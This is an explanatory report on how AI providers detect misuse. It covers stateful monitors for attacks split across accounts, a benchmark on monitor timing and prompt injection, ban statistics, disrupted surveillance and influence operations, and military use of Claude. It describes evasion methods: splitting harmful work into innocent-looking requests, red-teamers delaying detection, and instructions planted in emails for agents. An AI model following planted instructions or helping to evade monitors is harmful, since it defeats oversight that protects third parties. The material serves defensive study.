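People whose individual messages look alike can sometimes be told apart by reading more than one request. For example, when hiring software scores 200 CVs in separate requests, the ranking is visible only when the requests are read together. Attackers may divide their work deliberately. In one campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers split operations against about thirty targets into tasks that looked innocent, and Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

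Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for this situation. "Stateful" means that it keeps a record of earlier traffic, and "online" means that it works while requests are still arriving. It handles each new request as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor, which considers only the current conversation, gives it a suspicion score.
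2. Software converts the conversation into an embedding, so that the monitor can find similar ones.
3. The monitor assigns it to a group of related conversations, which can come from any account, or starts a new group.
4. If the current score is high, or the group has accumulated enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they form part of an attack.

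The grouping in the third step resembles Clio's, but Clio sorts a finished collection, and repeating that for every request would be too slow. Comparing a million earlier conversations with one another takes on the order of a trillion comparisons. Brown and colleagues instead compare each new conversation with a summary of each group, so the work grows with the number of groups. The monitor adds little delay to about 99% of traffic because it rarely needs the final, compute-intensive step.

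To test it, the researchers simulated attacks in which AI agents worked on security exercises, with each task split among accounts. They hid the attacks among harmless coding and web-browsing conversations from existing collections. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests, and the false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal.

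| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Current conversation only | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With history | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Current conversation only | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With history | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Current conversation only | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With history | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With history, the monitor caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate, and it could catch 85% of attacks with fewer than half as many wrongful refusals. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Earlier detection matters because a provider that reacts after an intrusion can close the account but can't undo the theft of data.

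The false-positive rates are nevertheless very high for real use. At 1.47%, a provider with 10 million harmless conversations would wrongly interrupt 147,000. Real misuse is also probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the researchers say that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. A provider would therefore need to set much stricter thresholds or use the monitor only to choose cases for further review. How much of the advantage would remain under those conditions is unknown.

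The study also had to stipulate how to classify dual-use requests. It counted security exercises as misuse so that there would be something to detect, which means a student working through the same exercises would have counted as an attacker. The study explicitly does not recommend that providers refuse such exercises.

Six testers with full knowledge of the system then spent two months attacking successive versions of it, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. They found ways to delay detection, which the researchers used to improve the design. They also found that ambiguous conversations stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false alarms. Surprisingly, the monitor was good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. People who try one tend to try variations of it, even after switching accounts. Brown and colleagues still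 conclude that a determined attacker can hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### When the harm becomes visible

A monitor that keeps a history has to decide when during a long task it has enough evidence to flag misuse. Most tests ignore timing and give full credit for a flag anywhere in a harmful conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also scored timing, using about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents.

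Under the "harm window" measure, a monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within a window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen passwords to the attacker, so the first flag must fall between those messages. A flag at message 1 would interrupt somebody who had done nothing wrong yet, and one at message 71 would come after the theft.

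The transcripts cover two kinds of misuse. In one, a user splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless. In the other, called prompt injection, somebody else has planted instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Studying the user's purpose would not reveal prompt injection, because the user doesn't share the harmful purpose.

The table shows results for four monitor designs, all run on Google's Gemma 4 model. Each design was allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts.

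| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided tasks caught | First flag in window | Planted instructions caught | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message; the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Full history; the intent behind the tasks | 96% | 17% | Could not stay within the 10% limit | |
| Full history; the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations that another step picks from the history; the agent's action | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

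The monitor that judged the intent behind the tasks caught more of the divided tasks than any other monitor, but it usually flagged them too early and did little better than chance on planted instructions. Judging the agent's actions worked much better overall. This fits the distinction between a stated or suspected purpose and a function, because an agent's actions are part of what the system does, regardless of who wanted them. A chatbot that only returns text gives a monitor less evidence.

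Even the best design placed its first flag in the window for only half of the divided tasks. This result is less bad than it sounds, because many early flags concerned preparatory steps, and only one of the 21 that the researchers inspected had no harmful content before it. Moving the start of the window four messages earlier raised the scores of five designs by 14 to 27 percentage points. An early flag is probably useful if it alerts a reviewer, but much more objectionable if it stops the agent automatically.

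In another test, Pramod and colleagues edited harmful transcripts so that the agent refused at the moment it would otherwise have committed to harm. On most models, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of these transcripts. The researchers count such flags as false positives because nothing harmful happened. That is sensible for a provider deciding whether to interrupt the agent. But a refused request may be quite good evidence of what the customer wanted, so it would be odd for a provider looking for dangerous customers to ignore it.

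The results are optimistic in some respects. The thresholds behind the timing scores were chosen using the test data, and fixing them in advance lowered the scores on divided tasks by about 12 percentage points on average. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools. Language models also decided where the harm began in the divided tasks, and two of them picked the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 transcripts checked, though people might well disagree too. A 10% false-positive rate would mean a million false flags among 10 million harmless conversations, so a provider could use these monitors only on traffic that another system had already flagged.

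### What linking sessions costs in privacy

Recognising a purpose spread over several sessions requires a record of the earlier ones. Nearly all of that record concerns people who did nothing wrong. In the example with 100 harmful conversations among 10 million, the provider would compare 99,999 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor is "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and that interrupting harmless users is an ethical question.

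The record's intrusiveness depends on how the provider links conversations. A history of one person's conversations can reveal an illness, a debt and a search for a new job, even if each conversation reveals little. Brown and colleagues group conversations by similarity, so their monitor can work without identifying users. It still needs the text of suspicious conversations, because a language model has to read them together. Grouping also makes one person's treatment depend on what strangers ask. If a class of security students all ask about the same exercise in one week, their moderately suspicious questions could push the whole group over the threshold, even though each question would have passed on its own.

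The benefit was that the simulated monitor caught about five more of every 50 attacks at the same rate of wrongful refusals. That could justify extensive record-keeping to stop attacks on hospitals or power grids, but linking anyone's sessions seems hard to justify for usage-policy breaches that do no serious harm.

Technical arrangements can reduce the loss of privacy. OpenAI's alert-only system, for example, keeps the text from its staff. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes another system, which entered public testing in November 2026. Anthropic's system looks for misuse spread over many requests from business customers whose data the company has agreed not to retain, and the conversations stay in each customer's own cloud storage. This should make monitoring acceptable to companies that would otherwise refuse it. But if different customers'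 records remain separate, the system presumably can't detect an attack divided among several customers, which is the case that Brown and colleagues' monitor addresses.

A provider can also limit what it keeps. It could delete conversations with low suspicion scores within hours, keep the rest for a few weeks, and compare accounts only for a short list of severe harms. Short retention would miss attackers who spread their work over months, but it would be enough to detect many ordinary patterns of use. For example, a provider could recognise a program that scores 200 CVs one at a time from an hour of activity on a single account, without older conversations or other customers' data.

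## What enforcement data show about real use

When a provider decides that a customer has broken its rules, it usually closes the account and sometimes publishes what it learned. Providers publish counts of banned accounts and appeals, reports on individual cases, and analyses of many banned accounts together. The case reports are the most useful for establishing what a system was used for, because investigators often examine websites, documents and customers as well as the conversation.

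### Bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). The figures in the other columns come from earlier versions of the page, for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and early 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 690,000 | 1.45 million |
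| Appeals | 36,000 | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 4.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |

Bans fell by more than a third and then doubled. Changes in enforcement seem at least as likely to explain this as changes in misuse. A ban may also have nothing to do with what the customer used Claude for. Earlier versions of the page mention only the usage policy as grounds for a ban, but the latest also lists breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and its rules on supported countries. The 1.45 million could therefore include someone who wrote harmless code from an unsupported country.

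The number of accounts does not show how many people were involved. In one case that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, one person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fabricated political news. In another, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass its own customers' requests to Claude. Conversely, one banned account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

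Anthropic overturned 1,700 of its 1.45 million bans, or 0.12%. This figure is closer to a minimum for the share of bans that were wrong than to an estimate of it, because there was only about one appeal for every 28 bans. A fraudster with 29 accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent customer may just switch to another chatbot. Anthropic also judges the appeals itself.

The headline figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover government requests for data and reports of child sexual abuse material, but do not include a total for banned accounts. OpenAI received 620 requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. It sent 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the American clearing house for them, up from 75,027 a year earlier. OpenAI explains that several reports may concern the same user or image, so the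 69% increase does not necessarily mean there were more offenders.

Anthropic's figures on the same subject show how strongly a count can depend on detection. The company reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first period, it describes using only hash-matching, which recognises copies of known images. For the second, it also lists classifiers, which can flag uncatalogued material. Some of the eightfold increase may come from growth in Claude's use, but the figures don't establish that abuse increased eightfold in six months.

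### Accounts banned for cyber misuse

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, in much more detail than a count of bans provides. Anthropic's automated safeguards and its investigators found these accounts. Guru and colleagues selected them from a larger number of bans because Anthropic knew enough about their activity to match it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. An account that Anthropic closed after one blocked request would rarely qualify, so the sample probably overrepresents persistent attackers.

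Anthropic summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques each summary described and matched them to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observed actions across 482 techniques. The average of about 17 actions per account is close to the median of 16 different techniques, so the analysis seems to count each technique roughly once per account, however often the attacker used it. The total therefore measures how varied the attackers' requests were, not how much they did.

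Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Its main example is writing malware, which 560 accounts (67.3%) did. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading to other computers in a network the attacker has already entered. These categories are much closer to function than a topic such as "cybersecurity" is. But some malware may never be deployed, and Anthropic can't always tell whether it was.

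Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the customer poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Security analysts often multiply such factors, but then an account with working malware and no known victim would score zero. Adding them gives such an account a score above zero, but it also means the score measures how worrying a case is rather than how much damage it did.

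The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they concede that better detection may explain part of the increase.

The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.50 in the first period to about 1.28 in the second. If the mix of attackers on the platform had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching and documenting higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to explain the whole rise. That would be a large improvement, but the child-safety figures suggest that a new detection method can have an even larger effect.

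Among techniques, account discovery, which attackers use once they are inside a system, rose by 8.9%, while phishing, which they use to get in, fell by 8.6%. This is consistent with attackers moving to later stages, but better detection of later-stage attacks would produce the same shift. Some real increase in risk seems likely, but its size is unknown. Guru and colleagues also claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, which may well be true but doesn't follow from shares of a selected sample.

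Counting the techniques used can also miss what makes an operation dangerous. A campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, which had about thirty targets, received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more techniques. The campaign stood out because the attackers had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human direction.

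### Cases in which the label and the function differ

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of them show how investigators can determine what an AI system is being used for when individual requests don't make it clear.

One customer in China had Claude process between 15 and more than 30 foreign news articles a day for "public opinion monitoring". The term sounds like the news monitoring that companies and governments everywhere pay people to do, and a request to summarise one of the articles would look much like a request from a press office.

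The documents that came out of this process catalogued dissidents, activists, ethnic minorities and people in the Chinese diaspora as threats to stability, and scored each item for political sensitivity. Some recommended enforcement measures that only a state could carry out. The customer had also told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government, and kept an operating manual for the daily reports. Anthropic linked a second group of accounts to the same customer through shared infrastructure. It has only medium confidence that the customer was a contractor working for government clients. The documents establish what the system was for, but Anthropic's account does not establish what officials did with the briefings or whether anybody lost their freedom as a result.

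Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it associates with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. The tools the units built with Claude included one for finding the identity behind a phone number and a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times utility while collecting people's identities. One unit also analyzed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

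The units' customers and shared infrastructure showed what the work was for. Both units fed a case-management system called Arman. A person's file in Arman held their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". One unit gave Claude the system's source code so that it could build a web interface. Anthropic also found evidence that senior officials had assigned work to the units.

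Some of this software did look suspicious, however. A phishing page for national IDs is suspicious whoever asks for it, so the safeguards failed on some requests that could have been judged from the text. Requests are harder to judge when a customer divides the work. A separate Iranian customer who was building malware and phishing pages had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but got more help after splitting the projects into small web-development tasks. In both cases, counting refusals would have made the safeguards look more effective than they were.

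One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build Lakana 360, a telephone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. It covers all three of the country's mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice across different SIM cards, and flags those who use encryption.

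Telecommunications engineers legitimately build interception systems in many countries, and the law usually controls who may use them. In this case, the design and the customer indicated misuse. At the subscriber's request, the component that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number stopped requiring a warrant, and the platform could keep the data indefinitely. An engineer removing a mandatory field from a form might send a very similar request.

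Claude designed the software but did not analyse the intercepted material, so a usage classifier could reasonably have classified nearly all of this work as coding. The 25 million figure counts the SIM cards the platform reaches, not the people the service has investigated. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* notes that the platform went into use with other models, which Anthropic's ban did not affect.

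An operator in Kenya asked Claude for batches of 50 posts written to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Some praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others said the opposition was falling apart. The operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands under the name of a marketing business.

A classifier that sorts by topic would put the shop posts under marketing and the others under politics, although both sets served to fake public enthusiasm. The request asked for text that sounded spontaneous, but copywriters often ask for natural-sounding text. Anthropic found the operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform. The reused template and the clusters of fake accounts amplifying the published posts then showed that the campaign was coordinated. Anthropic found no evidence that the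 government was involved or that the posts reached a real audience.

In another case from the same publication, no conversation would have revealed the fraud, even to a careful reader. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked with at least 25,000 users, who believed they were meeting real people and paid to keep the conversation going. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion or roleplay service. Whether such a service is roleplay or fraud depends on what the app tells its users, and the studio's marketing pages contained that information.

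### Operators who describe their own work

In other cases, customers say what they are using the system for. A Russian procurement manager sent Claude many mundane requests for price quotes, supplier searches and tender documents. The manager also had Claude write briefings for a director, which openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign, and the Russian one is a similar case. Its operators ran a "Social Research Center" that presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local staff apparently knew nothing of the Russian connection and did their research in good faith. Much of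 what the centre published seems to have been their original work. Calling it a research platform was therefore fairly accurate for most of the output, even though the operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. These reports were excellent evidence of what the campaigns were trying to do, but weaker evidence that they succeeded, because people have an incentive to exaggerate their results to a boss. OpenAI therefore investigated the claimed results and found that false stories placed in established media seemed to have reached more people than campaigns based on fake social media accounts.

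The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian campaign used seven fake journalists, whose bylines appeared on nearly 100 articles. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point scale and that they were the first it had considered high-impact.

Status reports also exposed a Chinese operation earlier in the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user had it edit status reports about a much wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers another group that asked for routine code and text formatting, then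 for help polishing work reports that described its security precautions.

Investigators were fortunate that these people also used ChatGPT for their paperwork. An operator who used it only for translation and wrote the reports without it would have been much harder to recognise. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent bureaucratic and careless operators, and they provide little evidence about how the most careful ones work.

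### From cases to rates

None of these sources shows how common a use is, because the ban counts and case reports don't include a denominator, such as the number of active accounts or conversations in the same period. If Anthropic had 50 million active accounts in a six-month period, 1.45 million bans would be 2.9% of them; if it had 200 million, they would be 0.7%. Neither percentage would be a rate of misuse, because many of the bans may concern location or fraudulent sign-ups.

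Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. That is sensible for warning other companies, but counting the cases by country would mostly show which operations Anthropic's investigators looked for, recognised and considered worth describing. If the number of published surveillance cases rose in a given year, surveillance might have increased, or the company might have found more cases because it had hired more people who read Persian.

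The publication gives a rare hint of the other activity around its most striking cases. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate biology research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to a Russian team developing a drone swarm had done only ordinary freelance work, so a list of banned accounts that put them under "weapons development" would mislead readers about how those eight were used.

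The biology cases also show that investigators may still be unable to determine a user's purpose when they have plenty of evidence. One grant application proposed to find the genes that smallpox-like viruses use to disable immune defences. That knowledge could help somebody weaken a virus or strengthen one. Anthropic established that the customer had reached Claude through a covert reseller, but says it is not asserting that the scientists in these cases intended harm.

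Enforcement data also omit most of the uses that the EU AI Act regulates. Anthropic's September publication covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the unauthorised copying of its models' abilities. None of these categories includes a recruiter who ranks CVs with a chatbot. Even a provider that forbids using its model for hiring decisions has little reason to investigate her, so the absence of hiring cases is not evidence that recruiters follow the rules.

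### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check what an operation published much better than they can check the provider's records. For example, Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one French advertising agency, and it published a sample of their addresses along with the technical identifier that linked them. A researcher can look up the sites' registration dates and compare their articles. On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published nearly identical stories about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. This is good evidence of coordination, but only Anthropic's logs can show that Claude wrote the stories.

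Independent investigations sometimes support the attribution too. Anthropic linked one surveillance product to the company S2T, and its findings closely match a leaked brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories described in 2023. In a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, outside investigators provided the tip and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Outsiders have less evidence in the Mali case because the platform runs on the intelligence service's own premises. Reports by human rights groups on detentions in Mali make the danger credible, but they don't confirm how the software works.

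Other providers hold some of the missing evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that operators may use different models at different stages. Companies do share such information, as the Kenyan tip shows, but the public sees only what they publish.

The best outside check on the counts is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online services to report on content moderation. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* accompanies figures in a standard, machine-readable format, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) refers to similar templates. A common format makes it easier to compare companies and notice changes in their figures. But Anthropic's reporting covers only certain features of its chatbot, and OpenAI's report for 2024 included ChatGPT accounts terminated for content-related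 violations. An account used to build an interception platform one function at a time, without breaking any content rule, could easily be missing from these figures.

Providers could make their figures more informative without naming any customer. They could publish bans by reason, alongside the number of active accounts. They could also keep an old version of each classifier and run it on a sample of new traffic. If last year's classifier flagged the same share of conversations as before while the new one flagged twice that share, most of the increase would probably come from better detection. Human reviewers could read a random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how much misuse both versions miss, although the sample would have to be very large if the misuse is rare.

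## Learning the use from customers: identity checks, contracts and public registers

Providers struggle to observe some of their most important customers, which limits what they can investigate. OpenAI gets alerts about some business customers and presumably also knows who pays the bill and how heavily they use the model. That could reveal a sudden change in activity, but not the reason for it. When customers use a model through Amazon or download it, the developer sees none of the text.

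On classified networks, a provider may see nothing of how its model is used. The most detailed public description is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores, and the software can't block anything. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the department or its main contractor, Anthropic can't change it or shut it down.

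Anthropic does hear from these customers when something goes wrong. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But customers have reason to complain about refusals and little reason to report that a model helped with something their contract forbids.

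A provider without logs depends on what customers say about themselves. It can check who they are before giving them access, or have them promise not to use the model in certain ways. Governments can also require organisations to list their uses of AI in a public register.

### Identity checks for security work

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for people who defend computer systems, in February 2026. When an attacker and a defender send the same request, the program gives OpenAI information besides the text to help tell them apart. According to SecurityBrief US, OpenAI wants to base access on a user's identity, conduct and other "trust signals".

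Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the checks were automated at first. OpenAI later added higher tiers for applicants who do more to show they are legitimate defenders. By then it was expanding the programme from a limited pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog.

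Approved users get OpenAI's existing models with fewer interruptions from safeguards. At the time of the expansion, users in the highest tiers could also use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that OpenAI had trained further for defensive work and that refused fewer security tasks. It could help analysts check a compiled program for malware or flaws without its source code.

These checks establish who somebody is, and perhaps where they work, but not what they do with the answers. A bank's security engineer can ask about a flaw to protect the bank or to break into another company. The checks help mainly by changing the mix of people who send requests. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a working demonstration of a flaw and five of them are attackers. If an identity check turns away four of the attackers and a tenth of the defenders, the attackers' share falls from 0.5% to about 0.1%. The provider can then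 answer more freely, although it still can't tell which request came from the remaining attacker.

In this example, the check also turns away about 100 defenders. They might be students, hobbyists or people whose identity documents the system does not accept. An attacker who steals an approved user's account passes the check without showing any documents.

A false statement can be expensive for the customer. Under OpenAI's terms, if use of the approved credentials breaks the programme's rules and a third party brings a claim over it, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Government bodies that can't lawfully accept the clause on third-party claims are exempt from it. OpenAI can also add conditions and go to court. The same terms restrict a separate government tier to approved users doing lawful, authorised defensive work.

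OpenAI can enforce these terms only if it finds out about a breach. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that some capabilities may come with extra restrictions where OpenAI cannot see how customers use them, as under Zero Data Retention. The extra restrictions are sensible because an identity check is much more useful when the provider can compare a customer's later requests with the work the customer described.

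### What export controls add

Governments have asked buyers similar questions for decades. Under US export rules, a company selling certain sensitive goods abroad must consider the end use (what the buyer will do with them) and the end user (who will end up with them). The same machine tool may need no licence if it is going to a car factory but need one if the exporter knows it is going to a missile programme.

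The Commerce Department, which administers most of these rules, expects exporters to notice when a buyer's explanation does not make sense. Its guidance lists an order for sophisticated computers from a small bakery as a warning sign. An exporter can't escape responsibility by avoiding the facts, because the rules treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it.

A trusted-access programme, like export licensing, asks who the customer is and what the work is for. But export controls have the force of law, and lying to obtain a licence can be a crime. Wilful violations of the main export control statute carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Officials can also visit a buyer to check whether the goods are where they should be and are being used as the buyer said.

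An inspector who visits a car factory and finds a machine tool there learns a good deal about its use, but finding a general-purpose AI model on an office computer reveals almost nothing about what the model is used for. Buyers can deceive exporters about hardware too. In December 2025, US prosecutors alleged that a smuggling network had obtained Nvidia's AI chips by giving false destinations and had relabelled them with the name of an invented company. Unlike an exporter, an AI provider that runs the model itself can end a customer's access at any time.

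### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department began with a contract for the department's use of Claude. The company had already loosened its usage policy for the department to allow uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon system selects and attacks people without a human decision. The district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or directly see what the department did.

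In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and the company refused.

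President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which let the department exclude it from certain contracts. He also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

Anthropic's case for the limits was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic said that "lawful" was too weak a limit because existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also said that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

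The department objected to any supplier veto over its operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had proposed at a December 2025 meeting that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Having to call a supplier for permission during an operation is clearly unattractive, but the department could have avoided that problem by choosing a different supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many.

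One of Michael's written complaints was that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. It rested on a comment an Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor, and the court record doesn't show what worried the executive. Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to the use. A provider that can't see its customer's prompts has few ways to learn about them except by asking. If customers treat questions as evidence of hostility, other suppliers will probably ask fewer of them.

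The courts have disagreed, partly because they were applying different laws. On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising its views on AI, and that Anthropic had no access that would let it interfere with a deployed model. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

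On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to worry that constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the judges also accepted that the department could fear changes to "Claude's design". This concern differs from remote access, since a company could train the next version of a model to refuse certain work. But the department tests each new version before using it, which should reveal at least the obvious refusals.

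The department may therefore continue removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, and Morse expects the full court to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

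Anthropic would not have learned how the department was using Claude from either side's preferred contract. The appeals court wrote in an April order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), that the department acted because Anthropic refused to authorise the two uses. The order does not describe a breach of the old terms. A prohibition gives the provider grounds to object to a forbidden use, but only after someone has discovered it.

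### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. The US military used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform made by the software company Palantir. According to the Pentagon's AI chief, cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines data from radar, satellites, drones and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposes ways to carry out the attack.

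Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The department used the model mainly through Palantir, according to Fortune (2026), and Palantir's chief executive said that "our stack" ran the language models. Accounts differ on what Claude did in the system. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) says that Maven used Claude and other tools to generate and rank targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

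On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 26 November.

In June, Amodei said Anthropic did not have access to the information and did not know "exactly how these models were used". He also said he thought the principle that a human makes the final decision had been followed. The Next Web points out that these statements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic may have had general assurances about how the department approves strikes, but those would not establish what happened in this strike.

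Press reports describe several failures but don't establish what the AI contributed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. In March, people who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed human error and old data. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the relevant systems were not connected. These accounts could all be true, since software can recommend a target because people gave it an outdated list.

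Confirming that a person decided on the strike would not show what Maven did. Officers might have taken the site from an old list and used Maven only to choose a weapon, or Maven might have proposed the site and an officer approved it within seconds. Claude could have helped with either, or it could have been summarising unrelated reports. A ban on fully autonomous weapons permits all of these uses as long as a person approves the strike.

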